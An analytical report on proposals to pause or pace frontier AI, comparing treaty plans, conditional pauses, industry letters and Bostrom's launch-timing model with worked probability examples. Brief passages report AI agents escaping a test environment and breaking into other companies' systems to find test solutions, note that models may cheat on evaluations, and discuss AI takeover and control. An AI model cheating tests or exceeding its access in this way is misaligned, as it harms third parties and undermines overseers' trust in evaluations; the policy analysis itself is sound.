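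Another reader wanted to make a collapse of the treaty less dangerous by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The companies' expert teams would also disperse. The reader expected that after a collapse, rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. With this addition, the risk under Plan S depends much less on how long the treaty lasts.

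One of the authors replied that this version of Plan S was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden projects. Another reply in the thread was that destroying the chips would help, but a world that made little use of AI during the treaty would gain much less from it. The next attempt at superintelligence would be slower, but people might know no more about alignment than before.

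Plan A has the opposite problem because it adds computing power while it lasts. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast, and one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same explosion would be about 600 times as fast and could take less than a day.

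Davidson adds that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already was. If it was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race couldn't be much worse. But if the risk was only 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could raise it greatly.

Two invented people, Hana and Ivo, show how this could decide the matter. Both give the treaty a 48 percent chance of failing.

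| | Risk in a race today | Risk if Plan A holds | Risk if Plan A fails | Total risk under Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 99% | 15% | 99.5% | 56% |
| Ivo | 10% | 2% | 50% | 25% |

Hana should support Plan A, but Ivo should prefer the race. He may still want a treaty. If it kept the number of chips from growing, and its failure only returned him to a 10 percent risk, his total risk would be about 6 percent. He could then support something like Plan A\* while opposing Plan A.

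Mutually assured compute destruction would help Ivo if it worked, because the extra chips would be destroyed before anyone could use them. Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The country that broke the deal could also copy its models elsewhere or defend its data centers with troops.

Davidson's greatest concern is that if one country cheated, the other wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centers. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centers, China can expect to lose its own, and the American models may already be safe elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would do this only if it still believed that an intelligence explosion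 could end in an AI takeover. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval.

He leans towards slowing the growth of computing power first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, which is close to Plan A\*. Governments could allow more chips later if this approach proved unsafe, but if they began with Plan A, they would find it very hard to give up the chips they had built. He isn't sure this order is safer, because more computing power makes it easier to build large models that reason in readable text, and people can check these more easily than smaller models whose reasoning they can't read. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

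### Cheap algorithms and hidden projects

None of these plans would work for long if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few ordinary computers. One reader thinks researchers will probably find and publish such an algorithm unless governments stop them. If so, the risk would be higher under Plan A and Plan A\*, which both allow research to continue, and under a version of Plan S that destroyed chips but left researchers free to publish.

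The reader puts the probability of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the major laboratories continue roughly as they have, which is compatible with Kokotajlo's "more likely than not". But the reader would close the laboratories and make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge, while Plan A requires companies to publish it. One author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe, but was open to stricter rules if there was the political will.

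The reader had proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Somebody pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret. The reader agreed that this would be very bad news and put the chance of extinction within three years at 95 percent. In that case, keeping the algorithm secret would mainly allow time for a rescue the reader can't predict. The same delay would be much more valuable to anyone who expects another decade of research to solve alignment.

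A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden architectural breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, which is some reason to think they will stay rare. The Plan A authors think a hidden project would be held back mostly by its lack of chips. In their scenario of Chinese cheating, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has around 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. Since companies publish their algorithms under Plan A, the project would also benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, which is another reason the authors want progress to come from chips.

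The same hidden project matters more under Plan S because everyone else has stopped. One author imagined that in 2040 diplomats are still arguing about how to restart AI development, while a secret project with 100,000 chips has improved its algorithms 10 to 100 times and is a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the same project would be far behind the legal ones.

The reader who wanted to destroy the chips was less worried about hidden projects, because governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories might not cheat, and spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding a hidden project if they did. The project's chips would also wear out after about five years. If a hidden project did build a stronger AI under Plan A, it could try to seize the huge data centers and large numbers of robots that the plan had created. Hidden projects could therefore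 make either plan the riskier one, depending on whether they would gain more from a lead over everyone else or from the infrastructure they could take.

This reader also doubted that governments could slow the growth of knowledge. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that seems to make its AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it asks for details, rival companies have copied the method. The reader thinks such rules could at most halve the speed of progress. If so, Plan A would delay superintelligence by less than its authors hope, and restrictions on chips would look better because inspectors can see and count them.

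### What people would do with the extra time

Kokotajlo thinks humans alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs doing the research, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human, could solve it in a few years. Plan A therefore needs AI systems that are already powerful enough to do that research.

Nate Soares of MIRI, an organization that has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that these researchers would help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes his view that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares suspects that the right answer is to stop pursuing superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people wouldn't listen. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the evidence it produced might persuade governments to switch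 to Plan S.

Another reader doubted that people could stay in control of millions of human-level AI systems for ten years. One author divided this doubt into two cases. If people can't control AI systems as capable as top experts, the pause should come earlier, at a capability level where control still works. If control works but alignment takes longer than expected, the pause should last longer. Both changes move Plan A towards Plan S, and a longer pause also gives the treaty more time to fail.

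Supporters of a long shutdown need something else that makes superintelligence safer over the decades. One reader suggested enhancing human intelligence, arguing that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, so the work should wait for people better able to do it. Someone else in the thread thought genetic methods could very probably raise intelligence by two standard deviations in the first generation, which would take a person of average ability to about the 98th percentile.

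An author replied that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster, since many employees of today's AI companies are already highly intelligent. If enhancement had to reach most of the population, the author expected it to take at least 40 years. At a 48 percent chance of failure per decade, a treaty would have a 7 percent chance of lasting 40 years. Enhancement could still matter sooner if a few unusually capable researchers were enough, though they would need time to grow up.

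A long delay might also give the world time to become safer by itself. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry noted how much more peaceful and democratic Europe has become since 1926. If China and the United States were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, restarting AI would be less dangerous. Alexander worries that the world could instead become less safe, and that the longer people wait for AI, the longer they face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics without its help. He thinks a delay of decades is worth these risks, but a delay of centuries is not. Someone more hopeful about politics and less hopeful about alignment research should want a longer delay.

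### Who would hold power

A longer shutdown may require broader enforcement. Alexander expects chips and algorithms to improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. Stopping that progress completely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Destroying the chip industry would reduce the problem, but governments would still have to stop people from rebuilding the industry.

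Critics object to Plan A on the same grounds. Ramez Naam, a writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepted that its authors meant to prevent that. Kokotajlo answers that a race would concentrate power too, because one to three companies could take over most work and secretly choose the values of the AI systems doing it. Under Plan A, many companies in many countries would reach the frontier, and outsiders could see how they trained their models.

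Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thought critics overlooked differences between kinds of pause. He thought a threat to shut down everybody's computing power concentrates power less than a rule that lets a few actors exclude people they dislike and exempt themselves.

Davidson worries that Plan A would strengthen China relative to the United States. Under the plan, China's share of the world's computing power rises from 8 to 20 percent by 2040, while the American share falls from 80 to 35 percent. China also learns the best algorithms. If the deal then breaks down, China is much better placed to win, and Davidson fears that its victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

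A human dictatorship isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, because people would still control AI. It counts instead as a loss of some of the future's value. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent under Plan A and 10 percent under Plan S. Plan S's lower risk then justifies an extra loss of up to 5.6 percent of the future's value (0.05 ÷ 0.90). If Plan S raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 12 percentage points, and life under one was worth half as much as in a free world, the extra loss would be 6 percent. This person should then choose Plan A, despite its higher risk of catastrophe.

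### If AI remains a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind all these plans. They expect AI to change the world more gradually, as earlier technologies did, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse.

The two kinds of danger call for opposite defenses. Limiting powerful AI to fewer owners reduces the chance that someone will build a superintelligence nobody can control. But making it widely available helps hospitals, small companies and security researchers defend themselves against criminals and hackers, and helps keep any single owner from dominating the rest.

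Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defenses spread across society that limit the damage when people misuse AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that attempts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. If an algorithm that needs little compute made chip controls useless, a country that had neglected its other defenses would be badly exposed. The essay warns that governments that fail to invest in resilience now may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

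Plan A partly addresses this objection because companies publish their methods and people everywhere can use the resulting models, although governments still decide where the chips go and how capable the models may become. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagreed with some of the scenario, praised it for spreading AI instead of keeping the best models for laboratories and governments. The objection applies more strongly to Plan A\*, under which a shortage of chips could leave many users without AI, and to Plan S, which would deny everyone stronger tools for defense.

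Buterin said he would side with the critics if he were confident AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were confident superintelligence was coming in 2030. Because he is unsure, he supports defenses that would help in either case, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that these defenses are worthwhile but thinks they wouldn't be enough against superintelligence. He also concedes that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

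How sure someone must be that superintelligence is close before supporting Plan A depends on how much the plan would help if it is and how much it would harm if it isn't. Suppose the plan would lower the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points if superintelligence is close, and would reduce the future's value by 5 percent if it isn't. If we ignore the plan's downsides in the first case, it is worth adopting when the probability that superintelligence is close exceeds one in seven, or about 14 percent.

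If only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe in the period they have in mind, someone with a baseline p(doom) of 20 percent must put the probability of superintelligence in that period at 20 percent or more. With these numbers, they can't reject Plan A on the grounds that superintelligence is too unlikely, but they could still reject it because they expect the treaty to fail and leave the world with 10,000 times as much computing power.

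## Conditional pauses and agreement between people with different estimates

People who doubt that superintelligence is close have little reason to accept the sacrifices Plan A requires. They would give up less under a conditional pause, in which developers or governments promise to stop building more capable systems if a stated warning sign appears, such as an AI passing a test of dangerous abilities. If the sign never appears, development continues and they give up very little.

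Two hypothetical people, Jana and Karim, disagree about whether AI will become able to copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there without help. Jana puts the chance at 10 percent and Karim at 90 percent. If AI gains this ability, both put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent with continued development and 20 percent with a pause. If it never does, they see no risk. Both also think a pause would reduce the future's value by 10 percent. Jana therefore puts the overall risk of catastrophe without a pause at 4 percent, and Karim puts it at 36 percent.

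The table gives the expected value of each option, with catastrophe worth 0 and survival without a pause worth 1.

| | Jana | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.960 | 0.640 |
| Pause now | 0.882 | 0.738 |
| Pause only if AI gains the ability | 0.972 | 0.748 |

Jana thinks pausing now is worse than never pausing, and Karim thinks it is better. But both like the conditional pause best. The promise only changes what happens after AI gains the ability, and they agree that pausing is then worth 0.72 and continuing 0.60. (The example assumes that early and late pauses lower the risk equally, which is often untrue in Gan's model.)

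Karim and Jana still disagree about how much the promise is worth. It adds 0.108 to Karim's expected value and 0.012 to Jana's. If the necessary tests and inspections lowered expected value by 0.02 whether or not the ability ever appeared, Karim would accept them and Jana wouldn't.

### The 2023 debate

In 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating whether to pause AI. An anonymous researcher at an AI laboratory wanted a conditional pause instead of an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the researcher's example, evaluators would test whether a company's models could replicate on their own. The company would stop when a model could do 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability, and would resume only after showing that the associated dangers wouldn't arise.

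The researcher thought a conditional pause would be much better than iterative deployment, but doubted that an immediate temporary ban would improve on iterative deployment at all. A later pause gives safety researchers stronger models to study. It might also last longer, because governments would have clearer evidence of danger by then. It is also easier to adopt, since nobody has to give up something they are already doing.

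Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire. In her view, people make AI safe by repeatedly watching how it misbehaves and correcting it. A pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She was also optimistic about alignment in general.

The anonymous researcher shared some of the worries about an immediate pause, especially that less careful developers would gain from it, but thought these would be less of a problem for a later pause with broader support. Belrose's optimism about alignment seemed irrelevant to the researcher, who wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic wouldn't change this view of pausing, because what matters is whether pausing "lets you do better than you otherwise would have done", which is what the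 risk difference measures.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was more alarmed but also supported conditional commitments. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if people built advanced AI soon, on roughly the current course. If everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once and stopped making more chips for large training runs. But he thought campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause, which he wasn't sure would help. He thought an American moratorium passed by law, with broad public support, would probably be good even before other countries joined. A pause based on executive orders that the next government would probably overturn seemed bad to him.

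Karnofsky therefore favored responsible scaling policies that commit companies to stopping if their safeguards fall behind. He thought people could accept such policies whether they found the danger far-fetched, expected safety research to keep up, or mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead. People who agreed to one set of conditions could demand stricter ones later, and he believed regulation would still be necessary. Unusually for an AI policy proposal, his argument doesn't depend on where the true risk lies within his very wide range. Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in the outcome through his marriage to Anthropic's president.

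Other campaigners accused companies of using these policies to make continued scaling look safe. One participant in the debate argued that governments that start negotiating after a model fails a test may finish too late, because climate treaties take a decade or more to arrange and even a treaty between two countries takes years. He would accept a conditional pause if negotiations began immediately.

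### An 89 percent estimate and an argument against pausing

Another person in the debate put the probability of doom at 89 percent, or 77 percent after allowing for other people's opinions, and thought public pressure for a pause might be necessary. The commenter's main fear was that competition pushes people towards results none of them want and new technology makes this worse. The commenter thought AI might finally let humanity control these forces, but only after "an immense feat of coordination".

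The person replying said that this fear of competition counted against pausing. Competition gets worse as more developers take part, they argued, so the first step would be to keep the number small by letting the few leaders race ahead as fast and as secretly as possible. Anyone who mainly feared competition should then be more strongly against public campaigns, and probably against conditional pauses too. The person replying did allow that at 89 percent, long shots that would usually do harm might be worth considering.

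The commenter partly agreed, and hoped that most large-scale research would shut down while one very careful organization continued with a large lead. But they also thought alignment was hard and that AI might improve very suddenly. Tests would still help stop the careful organization from accidentally building a misaligned AI. The 89 percent thus came from more than one danger. Fear of competition is a reason to have fewer developers, even if they go faster, while the difficulty of alignment is a reason to give them more time.

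They also discussed whose lives to count. In the commenter's example, a pause won through public pressure raises the total risk over about ten years from 82 to 89 percent but removes a 55 percent risk during the first five years. The other person calculated that people now alive would gain an average of 2.75 years of life from the pause (0.55 × 5) and later lose 2.1 years (7 percent of 30). Somebody who counts only those people should favor this pause, while somebody who wants the lowest total risk should oppose it.

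The benefit is also calculated on the assumption that public pressure would certainly produce a working pause. If the pressure always caused the later damage but produced a working pause less than about 76 percent of the time (2.1 ÷ 2.75), even people now alive would be worse off.

### A letter about slowing down if necessary

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that automated AI research could improve AI's capabilities faster than people learn to control it, and that no company or country would want to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the ability to slow down and didn't call for a pause.

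More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The 70 public comments in a saved copy of the list show how differently the signers see the danger (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but calls having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". Danny Sawyer of Google believes pacing AI could do more harm than good without proper care, but he signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

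Clyde and Hadfield are very unlikely to expect the same level of danger if things continue as they are. But none of the three states a probability of catastrophe, so all three baselines could in principle be the same.

OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. It said in a statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

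The signatories agree on less than Jana and Karim do. They haven't chosen a warning sign or promised to pause if one appears. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Dawn Song of Meta calls pacing "heavy-handed" and says it may never be necessary. They could easily disagree once the tools existed and someone proposed using them.

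### Choosing a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to make the idea more precise. It proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses for society or wider use of existing AI. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

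A conditional pause could attract people who disagree about how much automation will speed up AI progress. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and that a simple forecast by the research organization METR predicts AI will do over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. But even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, and Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Someone who expects no acceleration can accept a threshold that only a great acceleration would cross, because they don't expect it to restrict anyone.

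Many opponents of the letter may be in this position. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they want AI to go fast, but no faster than most signatories would accept. The signatories mainly want to prevent far faster progress. If he is right, the opponents would lose nothing under a suitable threshold as long as AI develops as they expect.

They could still object to the preparations, which go ahead even if no company ever crosses the threshold. A new regulator could abuse its powers, for example, or favor a few large companies. IFP tries to avoid this by recommending only measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center. It also wants to avoid rules that put careful companies at a disadvantage.

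IFP's proposal commits governments to less than the conditional pause of 2023. If a threshold were crossed, the government would only have to consider moving resources, and IFP doesn't ask anyone to promise in advance to follow the guidelines. The proposal is therefore easier to support but gives less assurance to someone like Karim.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He doesn't want them to stop training models, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

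Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now calls the situation "totally different". AI has begun to help build its successors. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei's change of mind resembles a conditional pause without a written condition. He opposed slowing down until he saw certain signs, then supported it.

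Amodei's argument for slowing down rests on a risk difference, although he doesn't put a number on it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, spent on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk". He expects so much from that time because he considers today's models a "gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong. Belrose feared in 2023 that a pause would leave researchers with models too weak to learn from. That objection has less force against Amodei's slowdown, which would come when models are much stronger.

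He proposes that each company first let outside evaluators check its safety practices, with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Unlike Amodei, he sees no need to wait for new laws or antitrust exemptions, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay and linked it to his own plan for a body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organizations must not control AI.

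According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Elon Musk, who believes AI is a greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. That is a different policy, and it wouldn't reduce the danger from models that companies use only internally, including models that do AI research.

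Some critics doubted Amodei's motives or his right to set the pace. The investor David Sacks questioned why Amodei was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone could share Amodei's view of the danger and still oppose his plan because they expect companies to choose limits that suit themselves.

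Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep China behind. He insists that it must not overtake the United States during a slowdown, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to it. He thinks these restrictions make a slowdown less risky, but they also make it harder for China to accept one.

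### Missed warnings and false alarms

Jana and Karim agreed because they assumed that the warning would always come in time and that developers would always keep their promise. If instead tests catch the dangerous ability 95 percent of the time and developers then pause 90 percent of the time, the pause happens in only about 86 percent of the cases where Karim wants it. The conditional pause is then worth 0.732 to him, so he prefers an immediate pause, which is worth 0.738. Jana still prefers the conditional pause, so they no longer agree.

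Karim needs the pause to happen at least 91 percent of the time. If pausing gave up 20 percent of the future's value instead of 10, he would accept about 45 percent, because pausing too early would lose more value.

One remedy is to set the threshold so low that a test is very unlikely to miss the danger. The anonymous researcher suggested pausing as soon as an AI agent passed ten of the replication tasks. But a low threshold causes more false alarms, and each one gives up 10 percent of the future's value without preventing a catastrophe. Jana would prefer no promise at all if the alarm sounded in more than about 13 percent of the worlds without danger, so she may reject a threshold low enough to satisfy Karim.

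Real tests are much less reliable than this. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in his comment on the employees' letter that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software faults. The Decoder reports that the models got onto the internet and attacked the site because they concluded it might hold the test's solutions. A developer who uses a test to decide when to pause has to expect that a capable model may cheat on it.

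IFP also warns that automated research could speed up progress quickly and with little notice. Testing every six months might be enough at today's pace, but too infrequent if AI made several years' worth of progress between tests.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Companies may also break their promises or rewrite them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its responsible scaling policy. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

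The competitive reason is that a careful company's pause can give the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei made a similar argument in September, when he wrote that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic could have changed its policy without changing its estimate of how dangerous AI is, if it had come to believe that one company's pause wouldn't reduce the danger.

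But the original promise was only worth making if the company would keep it with competitors close behind. That was always the likely situation, and a company that is far ahead gives up much less by pausing. Someone like Jana, who thinks the danger will probably never appear, loses little when a company weakens its promise. Karim and people like him have learned that a company may drop the promise before they need it, so they have more reason to demand a pause now or a law that companies can't rewrite.

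Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express reports a pause of a little more than two weeks in training OpenAI's latest model. This is some evidence that a company will act on a clear sign of danger even in a race, but it is weak evidence about whether one would pause for a year or two, during which rivals could catch up.

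Embedded evaluators could report a broken promise but couldn't remove the reason for breaking it. Amodei's plan relies on companies and countries slowing down together to remove that reason.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued again, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that people can change the size of the risk. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks good choices about training, testing and regulation can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy of developing superintelligence while setting an example for its rivals. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

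Their disagreement means the two could agree on when a conditional pause should start but not on when it should end. If Amodei is right, a company could resume once its practices matched the best in the industry. If Mowshowitz is right, resuming at that point would still be far too dangerous.

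## Bostrom's model of how much safety a delay must buy

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die of old age and disease in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have cured them. How much added safety would justify a year's delay depends on what a person values. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous a launch would be in each year and still want different launch dates.

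In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom looks for the best date to launch superintelligence, judged only by how long and how well people who are already alive can expect to live. He leaves out the vast number of people who might live in the future, whom he stressed in earlier work. He says the results don't by themselves support any policy. By "doom" he means that the launch kills everyone, which is narrower than catastrophe as defined earlier in this report.

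### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom's first model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. If nobody launches it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if a launch goes well, new medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

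If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than the 40 years they would get without launching as long as x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 percent. The rule for weighing what a policy gives up leads to the same answer. Never launching removes all the risk but gives up 97 percent of the value of the future, so only a risk above 97 percent could justify it.

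The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He compares the launch to dangerous surgery on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease.

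### The yearly improvement that justifies waiting

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. Suppose launching now carries a risk p, and a share m of people die of other causes each year. Suppose too that only life after a safe launch counts, because it would be so much longer than the years before it. A person then benefits only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. Waiting another year improves the second chance and worsens the first, and it pays as long as

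yearly fall in risk > m × (1 − p)

The right-hand side shrinks as the risk grows, because if launching now would probably kill everyone, most of the people who die during the wait would have died anyway. The table uses an m of 1 percent.

| Risk of launching now | Fall needed in a year (percentage points) | The same fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 19% |
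| 20% | 0.80 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.25% |

For someone who expects developers to launch as soon as they can, the risk in the first column is also the baseline probability. It determines how much a year of delay must reduce the risk to justify waiting. Someone who puts it at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent should both wait if a year of research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, which is 1 percentage point for the first person and 4 for the second. If a year removes only 2 percent, the first should launch and the second should still wait.

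Bostrom's models set m, the annual death rate, at 2.5 percent, because a constant death rate has to be 1 in 40 to leave people an average of 40 years. The real rate is lower. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Most of them are far from old, so their deaths will come later than a constant rate implies. His models therefore count about three times as many deaths during a short delay as would occur. At a risk of 20 percent, a year's wait would have to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points with his death rate, but by only about 0.6 with the real one.

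### How long to wait

The full model also counts the years people live before the launch and assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. This table from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the wait that maximizes average remaining life.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
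| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
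| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the published table repeats 14.3 years, apparently by mistake. The 31 years here come from the paper's formula.)

When the starting risk is low, its size mostly determines whether to wait at all. Someone who puts it at 1 percent should launch at once unless research removes 99 percent of the risk in a year, and even then should wait less than two months. Once the starting risk is above 50 percent, the speed of research usually matters more. If research removes half the risk each year, raising the starting risk from 50 to 99 percent adds only one year to the wait. But someone who starts at 80 percent should wait anywhere from zero to 14.3 years, depending on the speed of research. The longest waits come at slow to middling speeds, because very slow research makes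 waiting pointless and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

The speed of research also determines how much risk people should accept when they finally launch. They should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. The starting risk doesn't appear. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch at 18.6 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent and someone who starts at 99 both stop there, the second 6.5 years later. If research removes half the risk each year, both should hold out for 3.4 percent. (The simplified condition gives 19.2 percent instead of 18.6 in the first case, so ignoring the years before the launch makes little difference.)

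### Agreeing on the risks and disagreeing on the date

Lea and Milan, two more invented people, both think that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk and that research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. They therefore agree about the risk of launching on any future date. Lea values all years of life equally, while Milan discounts later years at 3 percent a year.

Lea should launch now, which gives her an average of 700 more years. Waiting 29 years would reduce the risk to 37 percent, but her average would drop to about 445 years because she might not live to see the launch. Milan should wait the 29 years. At his discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining life is worth 18. A safe launch would less than double the value of his life but multiply the value of Lea's by 35, so he has much less reason to accept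 the higher risk of launching now.

Bostrom also varies how good life would be after a launch and how much people dislike gambling with their lives. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| How a person values years of life | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 50% |
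|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 5% | 55.7 years | 12.5 years | 4.0 years |
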